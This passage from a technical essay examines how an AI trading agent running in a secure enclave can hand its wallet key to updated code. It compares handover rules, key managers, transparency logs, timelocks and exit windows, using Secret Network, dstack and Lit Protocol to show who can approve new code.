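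The cloud company therefore cannot read the agent's keys or change its code as long as the signing key stays secret and the firm does not help. This is useful if the firm is worried about its cloud provider. But the lender always depends on the firm, so it should set its terms as though it were lending to the firm itself.

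## Old code that hands its keys to approved new code

The firm can seal the wallet key to MRENCLAVE, so that the firm's signature alone can't unseal it, and still fix bugs later. To do this, it has to write a handover routine into the first version of the agent. The routine gives the key to a different program only if designated people have approved that program's measurement. Anyone who reads the source before dealing with the agent can see who those people are.

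Suppose version 1 requires signatures from both the firm and the lender. An update then goes as follows:

1. The firm publishes the source code of version 2. The lender reads it, compiles it and notes the measurement.
2. The firm and the lender each sign a statement approving that measurement.
3. The firm starts version 2 on the same machine as version 1 and gives version 1 the signed statements.
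4. Version 1 checks the signatures against two public keys in its own code. Nobody can replace those keys without changing version 1's hash.
5. Version 2 generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in a report, to which the processor adds version 2's true measurement. Version 1 verifies the report and compares the measurement with the approved one. Because both enclaves are on the same chip, this is called local attestation.
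6. Version 1 encrypts the wallet key with the temporary public key and passes it on.
7. Version 2 decrypts the wallet key, seals it to its own MRENCLAVE and starts trading from the same address.

The firm controls the machine, the disk and the network connection, so it can refuse to begin an update, but it can't make version 1 skip step 4 or 5.

After step 7, version 1's sealed file may still be on the disk, and version 1 can still open it. Even if version 2 has a stricter approval rule, anyone who can satisfy the old rule can restart version 1 and have it hand the same wallet key to another program. Deleting the file doesn't rule this out, because the firm may have kept a copy. The stricter rule takes full effect only when the agent generates a new wallet key and moves the money to the new wallet.

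### Rules that the enclave enforces

A lender can test any approval rule by asking what happens if the operator ignores it. Secret Network's public votes on upgrades failed this test before the migration. Its enclaves checked only SCRT Labs' signature, so the votes worked only if people honored them. In the handover above, version 1 will not release the key even if the firm breaks every promise it has made.

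However, the enclave can enforce only what it can check. All its information arrives through software that the host controls, so it can trust a message only if the message has a valid signature or some similar proof. Version 1 can verify that the lender's key signed a certain hash, but not that anyone at the lender read the code. Every enforced rule is therefore a list of keys and a required number of signatures, and the lender has to ask who has those keys.

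### The "special leases" of 2018

*It Takes Two to #MeToo*, by Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia of IBM (2018), describes an early version of the idea. Their system, EConfidante, stores complaints of sexual harassment and reveals them to the authorities only when two people have named the same perpetrator. A cluster of SGX enclaves shares one secret key that no human administrator has. An enclave passes the key to another only after verifying the other's attestation and confirming that both have the same measurement.

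Both enclaves also need leases, signed permissions that expire after, say, a day. At least k of the n administrators have to issue them. The leases stop a rogue administrator from running extra copies of the system, but they don't give anyone access to the complaints, which stay secret even if every administrator is corrupt, provided that the hardware is sound.

This leaves no room for a bug fix. In an appendix, Harnik and colleagues admit that upgrades undermine "the entire security premise of the system", but they propose including an override in the original enclave code. Given enough *special leases*, an enclave would pass the key to a program with a different measurement. They say this should happen very rarely and require consent from people above the regular administrators, such as senior managers, with the criteria fixed in the code. The proposal takes up one paragraph, and nothing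 in their list of the prototype's modules suggests that they built it.

The override substantially weakens the guarantee that nobody can read an unmatched complaint, because a certain group of managers can now agree to allow it. One advantage of the paper's design was that a court could not obtain the complaints by subpoena, since the administrators had no access to give. With the override, a court could presumably order the managers to sign special leases.

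### Secret Network's plan of 2023

Secret Network's problem was larger than the trading agent's, because every node needed the same seed and the approval had to come from a blockchain. A design that SCRT Labs proposed in October 2023 would have recorded two measurements on the chain, one for the current enclave and one for the next. Each upgrade proposal would include the new enclave's measurement, and a successful vote would write it into the second record. The old enclave would then check both records against block headers signed by validators with more than two thirds of the voting power. It would confirm that the first record matched its own identity, use local attestation to confirm that the second matched the new enclave, and send the new enclave the seed. The new enclave would seal the seed to its own MRENCLAVE, and the chain would resume.

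The plan needed at least two upgrades, because the first had to install the handover code before the second could use it. The plan also made a bug in that code much more dangerous. If the old enclave failed to recognise its successor, nobody could compile a version that would fix it.

The scheme also depends on the enclave having the right list of validators, since an attacker who could supply a false list could approve anything. Secret Network's *Enhancing Robustness of Current Validator Set in Secret Node Enclave* explains that the ordinary node software used to give the enclave each new list, and the enclave did not verify it. The only safeguard was that every block needed signatures from a minimum number of validators on a fixed allowlist. To fix this, the developers had the enclave issue a receipt when it processes a block. The receipt is a hash of the secret seed, the block's height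 and the hash of the next validator list. When the node software later submits the list, the enclave recomputes the receipt and rejects the list if the receipts don't match. Only enclaves have the seed, so the host can't forge a receipt. The first release had to accept one list without a receipt to get started, and the developers planned to remove that exception in later upgrades.

### The revision of 2024

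By late 2024 the developers had written the migration code, and *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing* describes what they had changed. Reading vote results directly from the chain's records was cumbersome, because the format is complicated and changes with new versions of the underlying software. In the revised design, someone sends a confirmation transaction after the vote passes. When the enclave finds this transaction in a properly signed block, it stores the new measurement as its approved successor.

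The nodes' ordinary software is supposed to discard a confirmation that has no successful vote behind it. This check happens outside the enclave, so the enclave enforces a narrower rule than the public one. It verifies that validators with enough voting power signed a block containing the confirmation, but not that the vote succeeded. This is only slightly weaker than the 2023 plan, under which a large enough group of dishonest validators could also have signed false records. In both designs, the enclave requires the agreement of the validators rather than the voters.

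The developers also had to guard against fake networks, which they called "scamnets". An attacker can download the official enclave, start a private network in which he has all the voting power, and approve a malicious successor. This is harmless on its own, because the private network has its own seed. But the real and fake enclaves have the same measurement, so on the same machine they derive the same sealing key, and each can open the other's files. If the seed and the approval were in separate files, the attacker could combine the real network's seed file with the fake network's approval file, and the official enclave would give the real seed to his program. The revision therefore keeps all the data in one sealed file. It also never lets either enclave reveal its sealing key during a migration, because a malicious successor on the fake network could use that key to open the real file.

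SCRT Labs had considered requiring its own yes vote for each upgrade, at least at first. The revision replaced this with a simpler condition, that the new enclave must have SCRT Labs' signature as well as network consensus. This was a significant change, although one forum reader called it "Very incremental", because the company's signature alone had previously been enough to get the seed. Under the new rule, SCRT Labs could block an upgrade but could no longer use its signature to read everything.

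A veto can still do harm if its owner leaves. In January 2026 Secret Network (2026) announced that release 1.24 would drop the requirement for SCRT Labs' signature, which it called redundant and "unnecessarily centralizing", so that other developers could build enclaves without the company. A few months later SCRT Labs decided to move its token to another blockchain, and its *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* set 1 September 2026 as the end of its support for the old network. Secret3, a group that wants to keep the network going, scheduled its own upgrade for 18 August in *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade*. If the enclaves had still required SCRT Labs' signature, Secret3 would have needed the company's help with every later release.

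### Version 1.18 and its emergency path

Version 1.18 moved the network to MRENCLAVE sealing in 2025. It also added an emergency path in case a serious bug in a new enclave stopped the network from producing blocks. An ordinary upgrade would then be impossible, because its approval has to be included in a block. Instead, validators sign a message containing the measurement of a repaired enclave, and an operator gives the message to the *old* enclave, which exports the keys a second time.

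The 2024 design accepted such a message on the same terms as a block, with signatures from validators holding at least 66% of the voting power, including a minimum number from the allowlist. *Secret Network v 1.18* offers a second option, signatures from any 11 of 25 validators named in the enclave's code. The developers wanted a fallback for the "very unlikely case" that validators with more than 34% of the voting power couldn't or wouldn't cooperate. They chose the 25 from long-standing members, institutions and projects to make collusion unlikely.

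The validators promise to use this path only in an emergency, but the enclave seems to enforce only the signature count. The developers planned to test the procedure on the live network without interrupting it, which would be impossible if the enclave released keys only during an outage. A check for an outage would also be hard to write, because a host can disconnect an enclave from the network and make a working chain appear to have stopped.

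Validators can also use the emergency path secretly. They collect their signatures in an ordinary file, and the old enclave needs nothing from the blockchain to act on it. To read the network's data, eleven listed validators could sign the hash of a program that prints the seed and run the export on one of their own machines, leaving no public record. Until the signature requirement was dropped, they would probably also have needed SCRT Labs, whose signature the 2024 design required on every build. Preventing this now requires 15 of the 25 listed validators to refuse.

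### Changing the seed

The migration ended with version 1.21, which introduced the new seed that the developers had planned in case someone had copied the old one. Old files sealed to the signer may also have remained on the nodes, and a program signed by SCRT Labs could open those. According to Secret Network's *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.21*, the network uses the new seed only for data that contracts write after the upgrade. The developers left the existing history encrypted with the old seed and said they would revisit full re-encryption later.

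Soon afterwards the network had to change its seed again. Two teams of academic researchers had shown that a person with physical access to certain Intel servers could forge attestations. One team used this on Secret Network's test network, where its fake enclave passed as genuine and obtained confidential data. New nodes receive the seed once they prove that they are running the approved enclave, so anyone who could forge that proof could get the seed by joining, without an upgrade. Secret Network said it had no evidence that anyone had done this on the real network, but in version 1.22 it replaced the seed, stopped admitting new nodes and restricted the network to a list of known ones. It planned to admit new nodes again by vote, or without a vote if they ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft can vouch for the machine's location.

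### Letting one application refuse

When Secret Network approves a new enclave, every application on it has to move, including those whose users distrust the new code. A reply to SCRT Labs' 2023 proposal suggested letting individual contracts opt out of a migration, which would protect their users even if most validators and the developers conspired against them. SCRT Labs liked the idea but pointed out that nothing restricts what a new enclave can do once it has the seed, so opt-outs would require redesigning the network's encryption.

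The reply named a technique that might work, *puncturable encryption*, which lets the holder of a key give up part of what the key can decrypt. The keys form a tree with the seed at the top. Each key produces two keys below it, and the contracts' keys are at the bottom. With eight contracts, the tree branches three times. To exclude contract 3, the old enclave withholds the seed and hands over three lower keys: one for contract 4, one that produces the keys of contracts 1 and 2, and one that produces the keys of contracts 5 to 8. The new enclave can then derive every contract's key except that of contract 3. The number of keys handed over grows slowly, to about 20 for a million contracts.

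The contract that refuses to hand over its key has the problems of a frozen agent. Once the nodes stop running the old enclave, nobody can use the contract's data. The protection also works only if every way of exporting the key is blocked, because an emergency export of the whole seed would release contract 3's key too. The idea appears only as a proposal in the forum thread, and SCRT Labs' published migration plan doesn't include it.

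### Handover through a key manager

A key manager can release keys to new code in place of the old version. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, describe one called PALÆMON, which runs in an enclave and releases secrets to applications whose measurements appear in a written policy. A board approves every change to the policy. If up to *f* members might be dishonest or careless, *f* + 1 must approve, so that at least one reliable member has agreed. Gregor and colleagues say organisations usually require every member to approve. The policy can also give individual members a veto. A company could demand one before it entrusts its data to an application, and the lender could do the same before extending credit.

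Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes the two contracts behind the approved list in dstack. DstackKms, which some of Phala's other pages call KmsAuth, sets the rules for the key manager itself, and DstackApp represents a single application. When the trading agent starts, it sends the key manager an attestation quote. The key manager verifies the quote, then checks in DstackApp that the hash of the agent's configuration file is on the approved list and that the machine is allowed to run the agent. It releases the keys only if both checks succeed. The configuration file includes the full list of software containers to run, so even a changed version tag needs a new approval, as Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* notes.

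The old version plays no part in this, so the firm can replace an agent that crashes at startup. A handover between two enclaves would work in that case only if an older working version still had the keys. The new version also gets the same keys. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), an application's identity normally comes from the hash of its first configuration and doesn't change after updates. The key manager derives the application's keys from that identity, so version 2 gets version 1's wallet.

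Whoever owns the DstackApp contract can add to the approved list, so the guarantee depends on the owner:

- **One person.** By default the owner is the wallet that created the contract. Phala says this owner can update the agent with a single command, and the change takes effect at once. This is better than signer sealing, because the firm can't approve a program without a public transaction. But the lender may see that transaction only seconds before the new code gets the wallet key.
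- **A group of signers.** The owner can be a multisig, a contract that acts only when enough of its members have signed. Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, with a two-thirds threshold. As with a split signing key, the second organisation matters more to the lender than the number of signers.
- **A timelock.** The owner can be a contract that makes every change wait, typically 24 to 72 hours, which gives the lender some notice.
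- **Nobody.** Phala's *Multisig and Governance* warns that the firm will never be able to update the application again if it transfers ownership to an address that can't sign. A firm could do this on purpose to freeze its agent.

The last option is less fragile than a key sealed to one chip, because the key manager can release the keys to a second machine. However, the owner also controls the list of permitted machines, so the firm should approve several machines, or allow any machine, before it gives up ownership. Otherwise one broken server could still make the money inaccessible.

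The lender should read the whole approved list, including the entries for old versions. Any program whose hash is on the list can obtain the wallet key, and old hashes stay until the owner removes them. If version 1 has a bug that leaks the key, the firm can restart it without asking anyone. Removing a hash only prevents future releases of the key, so a malicious program that was on the list for ten minutes may already have copied it.

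Giving up DstackApp also doesn't remove the DstackKms owner's power. On Phala's cloud service, Phala operates that contract for all customers. Phala says the shared contract keeps a list of approved operating-system images, although it also says on the same page that there is "no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle". An image that copied the agent's secrets at startup would be as harmful as a bad version of the agent.

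The owner of DstackKms may also be able to change the key manager's own program. According to Zhou and colleagues, the governance contract records which versions of the key manager are valid. In the simpler of their two designs, every node has the same root key and derives every application's keys from it, so a node running a malicious approved version would receive the root key. In the other design, each node has only a share of the root key, and an attacker has to compromise several nodes. Even the rules in DstackKms can change, because the contract sits behind a proxy, an address that forwards calls to replaceable code, according to Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts*.

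The key manager needs careful inspection for the same reason. Two zkSecurity consultants reviewed parts of dstack in May and June 2025 and found a way to leak secrets under the default key manager. They recommended a separate audit of the key manager and related processes because their review had overlooked some of them.

### Who approves releases at Lit Protocol

Lit Protocol manages keys for other people's applications, and its current system, Chipotle, uses the dstack contracts. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* describes a release as two separate actions. A multisig adds the new hash to the approved list, and the company's build system deploys the new program. A program deployed without approval gets no keys, and approval has no effect until the program is deployed.

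Before approving a hash, the signers are supposed to check that it came from reviewed source code, that they can reproduce it themselves, and that the changes since the last release are acceptable. The contract only counts signatures, so these checks again depend on the signers keeping their promise.

Lit can change the code of its live service alone. Any two of four signers must approve a change, but according to Lit's documentation, the company controls all four keys. Lit's claim that no single party can push code is therefore true only if "party" means a person, not a company. An approval takes effect as soon as the signers execute it. Lit owns both the application contract and the key manager's contract through the same multisig, so a customer at least has only one group to assess.

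Customers who want more control can host the system themselves. They deploy their own contract, choose their own signers and can stay on one reviewed version for as long as they like. This suits a customer who distrusts Lit, but it doesn't help the lender, because the trading firm's signers would then choose the code that handles the wallet key instead of Lit's signers. Under either arrangement, the lender would need to be one of the signers, with a threshold that the others can't reach without it.

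### The weakest route

A party can get the key by meeting all the conditions of any one route, so adding a route can only make the key easier to get. The operator's claim that the agent is independent is therefore only as strong as the route the operator could most easily use.

Secret Network's routes to its seed show how much this matters:

| Route | Who has to cooperate | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
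| Signed program, before the migration | SCRT Labs alone | None |
| Ordinary upgrade after version 1.18 | Validators with about two thirds of the voting power, plus SCRT Labs while its signature was required | The approval appears in a block |
| Emergency export by voting power | Validators with 66% of the voting power | None required |
| Emergency export by list | Any 11 of 25 named validators | None required |
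| New node with a forged attestation, before version 1.22 | One person with a vulnerable server and the right equipment | What looks like an ordinary new node |

*Secret Network v 1.18* says that after the upgrade only code "explicitly approved by the community" can ever access the secrets. The ordinary route roughly supports this, but the emergency list doesn't, because 11 validators can approve code without a vote and without holding any particular share of the voting power. The forged-attestation route was weaker still, because it didn't require anyone to approve new code.

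Whether data is safe from SCRT Labs also depends on when it was written. The company could have a copy of the original seed, so data written under that seed can't be assumed safe from it. Data written after the seed changed is better protected, because an approved handover requires either validators with about two thirds of the voting power or 11 of the 25 members of the emergency list. The company can't approve a handover alone unless it controls one of those groups, so it matters who is on the list as well as how many must approve.

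There is still a good argument for the emergency list. Without it, everyone's data could have been lost for good if a faulty enclave had stopped the network while a third of the voting power was unreachable. But the developers could have set stricter conditions for using the list, such as requiring 18 of the 25 or giving an outside party a veto. Such conditions would make collusion harder but recovery less certain.

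The trading firm faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent gives the wallet key to new code only when the firm and the lender both sign the update. In case the lender goes out of business, the firm adds a backup rule that lets any three of its five engineers approve an update. The lender's signature no longer protects the lender, because the firm can always use the backup. If the backup instead requires both the firm and an independent trustee to sign, the firm can still replace a lender that has closed, but it can't take the key by itself.

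## Public notice and a delay before an update takes effect

A handover rule determines who can approve new code, but the approval may come only seconds before that code gets the wallet key. The firm can do better by publishing every version in a record it cannot edit and accepting a fixed wait after each announcement before the new version gets the key.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but not edit. Most logs arrange their records in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. If the operator alters an old record, the root changes. The tree also allows a short inclusion proof, which shows that a record is under a given root, and a short consistency proof, which shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new records at the end.

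Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Papaya*, describe such a log for enclave code at Meta. The company trains a model on people's phones, for example to predict the next word they will type, and an SGX enclave helps combine the phones' results so that Meta's server learns only the total. Each phone checks the enclave's quote before it sends anything. If the phone compared the quote with one hash fixed in its own software, Meta could never change the enclave without updating every phone at the same time. With a log, the phone can accept new versions:

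1. Before Meta releases an enclave program, it adds the program's hash to the log.
2. When a phone connects, the server sends the enclave's quote, the latest root and an inclusion proof for the program.
3. The phone checks all three and stops if any check fails.
4. Anyone can download the log, rebuild each program from its source code, and look for code that departs from the published design.

The phone relies on auditors to review the code, but nothing requires it to wait for their review. Meta could log a program and start using it a minute later.

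A phone can protect its secret by breaking off the connection, but the lender can't protect the trading agent's wallet key this way because the key is already inside an enclave. The log protects the wallet only if the program that releases the key checks the log first. In the trading agent, that program is the old version's handover routine or the key manager.

### Recording code before it runs

In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) build the record into the enclave. They consider a company that splits its customers' secrets among several machines, so that a thief who breaks into one learns nothing. This fails if the company administers all the machines, because a thief who steals the company's credentials can get into every one.

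Their solution is to seal a small, general-purpose program, which they call a framework, into the enclave on each machine. The framework never changes and treats the application's code as an input. To update the application, the developer signs the new code and sends it to the framework, which checks the signature against a public key fixed at the start. Before running the code, the framework adds the code's hash to a log and alerts clients to the coming update. The log is a hash chain, in which every entry contains a hash of the entry before it. The new code then runs in a sandbox, a compartment it can't reach out of. Without the sandbox, a malicious update could suppress its own announcement or rewrite the log.

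Dauterman and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and timed one cryptographic signing step. It took 10.2 milliseconds as an ordinary program, 14.9 in the sandbox, and 15.8 in the sandbox and the enclave together. This is a large relative slowdown, but it would hardly matter for an agent that waits seconds for a language model to answer.

The quote from an agent built this way contains the framework's hash, which is the same whatever application is running. A lender must therefore also ask the framework for the current application's hash and for the history. As with any frozen program, nobody can fix a bug in the framework.

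The design aims only to detect bad updates. It is modeled on certificate transparency, the public logging of website certificates, which lets people discover a bad certificate but doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. The paper acknowledges that the design offers limited protection when the developer is the attacker, because a developer can publish code with a backdoor that readers are unlikely to find. For highly sensitive applications, it suggests that developers consider giving up updates altogether.

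If the trading firm signs a version that sends the $1 million to its own account, the framework logs the hash, alerts the lender and runs the code. The lender then has strong evidence for a lawsuit, but the money is already gone. The log does prevent the firm from copying the key in secret, so any theft risks its reputation and a lawsuit. How much that deters the firm depends on whether its future business is worth more than the wallet.

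### Different logs for different readers

Merkle tree proofs show that a log is consistent with itself, but not that everyone is looking at the same log. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe two ways to exploit this. In a *rollback*, the operator shows an old history that was once correct. In a *split view*, it shows conflicting histories to different readers. For example, the trading firm could show auditors a log with only harmless versions, while the lender's copy includes a malicious one. Huba and colleagues answer that phones and auditors fetch the root through the same interface, but this works only if the server gives everyone the same reply. The usual remedy is for readers to compare the roots they have received, or for independent witnesses to sign each root.

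The log can also run in an enclave, where the operator can't tamper with its code. But the operator can still start two genuine copies of the log service, write to one and show readers the other, and both copies will pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues close this gap in a system called CORDE, which records every piece of private data that an AI agent sends outside its enclave. The same method would work for code versions.

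The CORDE log generates a key pair inside its enclave when it starts, and the public key identifies the log. The agent's enclave writes only to the log with that public key and reports the key to anyone who connects. A user who later reads the log checks that the same key signed the records. The log also numbers each user's records consecutively. The reader sends a fresh nonce, the log signs it together with the latest record number, and the reader checks that no number is missing. In a test with 723 tasks, all 13,402 tool requests that the researchers observed from outside matched a record, and logging lengthened the average task by 0.44%. An agent changes its code far less often than it calls a tool, so logging code versions would take almost no time.

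This design still requires some trust. CORDE assumes that the operator can't clone or roll back the log's enclave while it is running. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, the log loses its identity and readers get an error. Someone also has to tell the lender which public key is correct. Shiina and colleagues leave this outside their design but mention that a separate transparency log could distribute the key.

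A public blockchain makes split views much harder because many independent computers keep the same history, so the approved list in dstack's contracts already works as a log of code versions. Flashbots is considering a similar arrangement for BuilderNet, its network for assembling Ethereum blocks inside enclaves. *X-Post*, a note on the group's forum, lists a complete on-chain record of all changes as one benefit. The lender still has to read the chain through its own node or several independent services, since a single service could show it an outdated copy.

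### Timelocks

A timelock is a contract that makes every change wait. In the setup that Phala recommends for dstack, the timelock owns the contract that controls which code gets keys, and the operator's group of signers can only submit requests to the timelock. For the trading agent, a release would go as follows:

1. **Queue.** The signers schedule one exact change, such as adding the hash of version 2 to the approved list. Anyone can see the entry and the earliest time at which it can take effect.
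2. **Wait.** Until then, the contract rejects any attempt to carry out the change.
3. **Execute.** After the wait, someone sends a transaction and the timelock makes the change. The firm chooses in advance whether anyone may do this or only certain addresses.
4. **Cancel.** Until the change takes effect, a party with the right to cancel can delete the entry.

The firm can start version 2 on its server at any time, but the key manager won't give that version the wallet key before step 3. The contract takes the time from the blockchain, so the host can't shorten the wait by changing a machine's clock. The timelock gives the lender time to act, but the lender can veto the update only if it has the right to cancel.

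The details of the contract can make a delay worthless. Some timelocks let a queued change be executed at any time after its wait ends. The firm could then queue a harmful update, leave it for a year, and execute it without further notice. The lender therefore has to check for changes that are ready as well as those still waiting. Changes to the delay itself must also go through the queue, or the firm could first set it to zero.

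### The exit window

A delay helps the lender only if it is long enough for the lender to get out. The exit window W is the time to spare:

W = D − n − x

The lender's time to spare is W = D − n − x, where D is the delay before the update takes effect, n is the time the lender needs to notice and check the change, and x is the time it needs to withdraw. With a delay of 7 days, 2 days to notice and check, and 3 days to withdraw, the lender has 7 − 2 − 3 = 2 days to spare. If withdrawal takes 14 days because the funds are locked, W is 7 − 2 − 14 = −9. The new code then gets the wallet key nine days before the lender can withdraw, so the delay doesn't protect the lender.

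It is easy to underestimate n, which includes the time between checks of the queue, the time to rebuild the program from source, and the time to read what changed. A lender that checks every three days and needs two days for the review may take five days in the worst case, which lowers W in the example from 2 to −1.

Avalanche, a blockchain whose validators deposit tokens as security, locks those deposits for at least 14 days, though its *ACP-273* proposes to cut the minimum to 48 hours. A validator on the current minimum waits at most 14 days, and one that has already served ten of them waits only four. Citrea's *Reduce the xCTR Unstaking Period to 14 Days* (2026), a proposal from another blockchain project, would let people withdraw a staked token after 3 days with a 50% penalty, which shrinks steadily to zero by day 14. If an update took effect after 7 days and a holder needed 2 days to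 check it, the holder would have 5 days left to withdraw, and withdrawing on the fifth day would forfeit about 41% of the tokens.

### L2BEAT's rules for rollups

Ethereum's rollups have the most developed public rules on this problem. Their users deposit money in contracts that somebody can often change, much as the lender depends on an agent whose code somebody can change. Yet IPTF, an Ethereum task force on privacy for institutions, cites a 2025 study in which 86% of 129 such projects allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. IPTF adds that an escape route gives no meaningful guarantee if the operator can remove it with an upgrade.

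L2BEAT, a website that rates rollups, sorts them into three stages. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets no exit requirement at Stage 0. At Stage 1, upgrades from anyone other than the rollup's security council need an exit window of at least 7 days, a rule still in place in July 2026. At Stage 2, users must have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, even if the community voted for it. L2BEAT defines the exit window as the whole time in which users can leave, so they must also notice and check the change within it.

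The table uses delays D of 3, 7 and 30 days and keeps n at 2 days. Three days is the top of the range Phala calls typical for dstack, and 7 and 30 days are L2BEAT's minimums. Two of the withdrawal times come from Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, which describes a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase.

| Time to withdraw (x) | W if D = 3 | W if D = 7 | W if D = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (Base, faster route with two kinds of proof) | 0 | 4 | 27 |
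| 2 days (Avalanche, proposed minimum) | −1 | 3 | 26 |
| 3 days (the lender in the example) | −2 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 days (Base, ordinary route) | −4 | 0 | 23 |
| 14 days (Avalanche, old minimum) | −13 | −9 | 14 |

The ordinary withdrawal route on Base took 7 days until a recent upgrade. Like many rollups, Base accepts a reported result unless someone challenges it within a set period, and withdrawals have to wait for that period to end. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* of April 2026 cut the minimum challenge period at Stage 1 from 7 days to 5. This shortens x rather than the exit window, so it gives users more time to spare.

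The new five-day minimum allows one day to get a challenge onto the chain when an attacker is bribing block producers to leave it out. L2BEAT estimates that a defender would have to offer a fee of about $14 million to succeed within a day if the attacker were willing to spend $100 billion. The other four days allow for network failures, for which Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had suggested an upper bound of 12 hours based on past incidents. Stage 2 keeps the 7-day period in case a majority of Ethereum's validators turn hostile, since the community might need about six days to organise a version of the chain without them. An attacker could also try to stop the lender from exiting by keeping its withdrawal off the chain.

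### Emergency councils

A 7-day delay is dangerous if someone has just found a bug that lets thieves take the money. Rollups therefore have security councils that can upgrade the contracts at once. L2BEAT accepts this at Stage 1 if the council has at least 8 members, at least 75% of them must agree to an upgrade, and their names or pseudonyms are public. With eight members, six must sign, so any three can block a change. L2BEAT's *Stages update* says the 75% threshold is meant to leave at least "half" of the power with the rollup's proof system, the automatic check on whether its reported results are correct. L2BEAT also counts several keys held by one organisation as a single member. By that rule, the four signing keys that the company behind Lit Protocol controls would count as one member.

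At Stage 2, the council may act quickly only on a bug that the blockchain can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, warns against moving to this stage too early, especially if it takes effort away from making the proof system sound. There is some disagreement about how fast rollups should give up their councils. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that rollups not rely on a council at all when there is no bug. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a reply on the forum of the rollup Starknet, would move the long exit windows and the bug-only council to a new Stage 3.

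The Stage 2 rule would be hard to apply to a trading agent, because a contract can detect two contradictory proofs but not a bad trade or a subtle leak. An emergency council for the agent would therefore decide for itself what counts as an emergency. The firm could instead limit the council to cancelling queued updates, stopping trading and returning deposits. Without the power to approve new code, the council couldn't take the wallet key, but it also couldn't repair a broken agent.

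Buterin suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, so that everyone else has time to act. This is sensible when a thief is trying to withdraw stolen money. But if a member used this power against the lender while an update was queued, x would rise from 3 days to 10 or 17, and with a 7-day update delay W would fall to −5 or −12. A pause on withdrawals should therefore also pause the countdown on queued updates.

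Lido, a service that pools deposits for staking on Ethereum, lets depositors lengthen the delay by objecting. *Dual Governance*, a note on its research forum, limits the period for signaling a veto to 45 days, plus 3 days for the signal to wind down. A tiebreaker committee can end a deadlock only after governance has been locked for a set period, which was one year when the note appeared. The note raises the upper limit on that period to two years.

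### Who can leave

A delay protects people by letting them withdraw something before the new code takes effect, so it works best for money. A lender can call in its loan, and a depositor can ask for a refund. Even then, the protection depends on how many others are leaving, because those who see the queued update first are paid first. Suppose the agent owes its $1 million in equal shares to ten depositors and can sell its positions for only $150,000 a day. One depositor can leave in a day. If all ten ask on day 2 of a 7-day delay, the agent can pay out $750,000 by day 7, and the new code controls the remaining $250,000.

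Customers can't withdraw their data in the same way. A customer that has shared its trading plans with the agent can stop sending more, but the agent already has those plans, and the new version will be able to read whatever the old one hands over. The old version could offer to delete the plans on request, but this would help only if the host could not restore an earlier encrypted copy of the agent's storage, or if the old version withheld the key to that customer's data at the handover.

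The agent's own property also goes to the new version, including its wallet key, passwords, credit record and any money it has. A delay would have done very little for tee_hee_he's Twitter followers, because they had deposited nothing. They could have stopped reading, but whoever controlled the new code would still have received the account.

### What a delay lets the lender conclude

When the queue is empty, the lender can conclude that no new code will get the wallet key for the next D days. Each day that the lender checks and finds the queue still empty, that period moves forward by a day. With a 7-day delay, this assurance never extends more than about a week ahead. If nobody could ever change the agent, the lender could conclude that no new code would ever get the key.

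This conclusion requires both an empty queue and an approved list that contains only versions the lender has checked. The timelock must control the key manager's contract, the application's contract, and the power to replace the code of either. There must also be no emergency route around the wait. Changes to the agent's model or settings can also bypass the queue if they don't need a new hash.

The lender can set its loan terms to match the delay. If the agent has a 7-day delay, a fixed 30-day loan leaves the lender exposed for most of the term, because an update could take effect before the loan is due. If the lender needs 2 days to notice and check an update, the firm must have to repay within 5 days of a demand for the lender to get its money back before the update takes effect.

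### Which platforms enforce a delay

In dstack, the operator decides whether updates are delayed. Phala describes multisigs and timelocks as "optional security enhancements, not part of dstack". Its deployment guide says a single owner with no delay is suitable for development and testing, and recommends a timelock and a group of signers for real use.

Phala's *Upgrade Procedures* is written as if every operator had followed that advice. It tells operators to wait for the timelock before they deploy a new version and warns that upgrades "cannot be rushed", which is true only if the operator has installed a timelock. It also states that the group of signers must be the administrator of the replaceable contracts, while the deployment guide tells operators to confirm that the timelock is the owner. If the signers could replace a contract's code directly, they could bypass the wait. The lender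 shouldn't rely on either page, but it can look up on the blockchain which address owns each contract, whether that address is a timelock, how long the delay is, and who can queue, execute and cancel upgrades.

Lit Protocol's service has no delay. The Flashbots forum note lists an audit trail and less dependence on Flashbots among the benefits of its framework, but not a waiting period. None of the three forces its operators to wait before an update takes effect, so the lender has to check each agent separately.

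A firm that wanted to bind itself could put the delay in the agent's code. The handover routine in version 1 would release the wallet key only after verifying proof, in properly signed blocks, that the approval of version 2 had been public for at least D days. Dauterman and colleagues' framework could include the same rule, because it already announces each update before running it. The hash that the lender checks in the first quote would then cover the delay, and the firm could not remove it without waiting the same D days.

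## Votes by token holders

A timelock gives the lender advance warning, but the firm still decides what each update contains. The firm could give up that decision by issuing a token, a unit of cryptocurrency that anyone can buy, and letting the holders vote on every update. Each token normally carries one vote, so people who hold more tokens have more influence.

### From proposal to new code

With the approved list of a key manager such as dstack, the firm would make a voting contract the owner of the list. An update then goes as follows:

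1. Someone submits a proposal containing the measurement of version 2 and puts down a deposit, which discourages frivolous proposals.
2. Token holders vote for a fixed period.
3. The contract checks that enough tokens voted (the quorum) and that enough of them voted yes.
4. If both tests succeed, anyone can tell the contract to add the measurement to the approved list, immediately or after a timelock.
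5. The key manager releases the wallet key to version 2.

The firm can't skip the vote, because the list accepts changes only from the voting contract.

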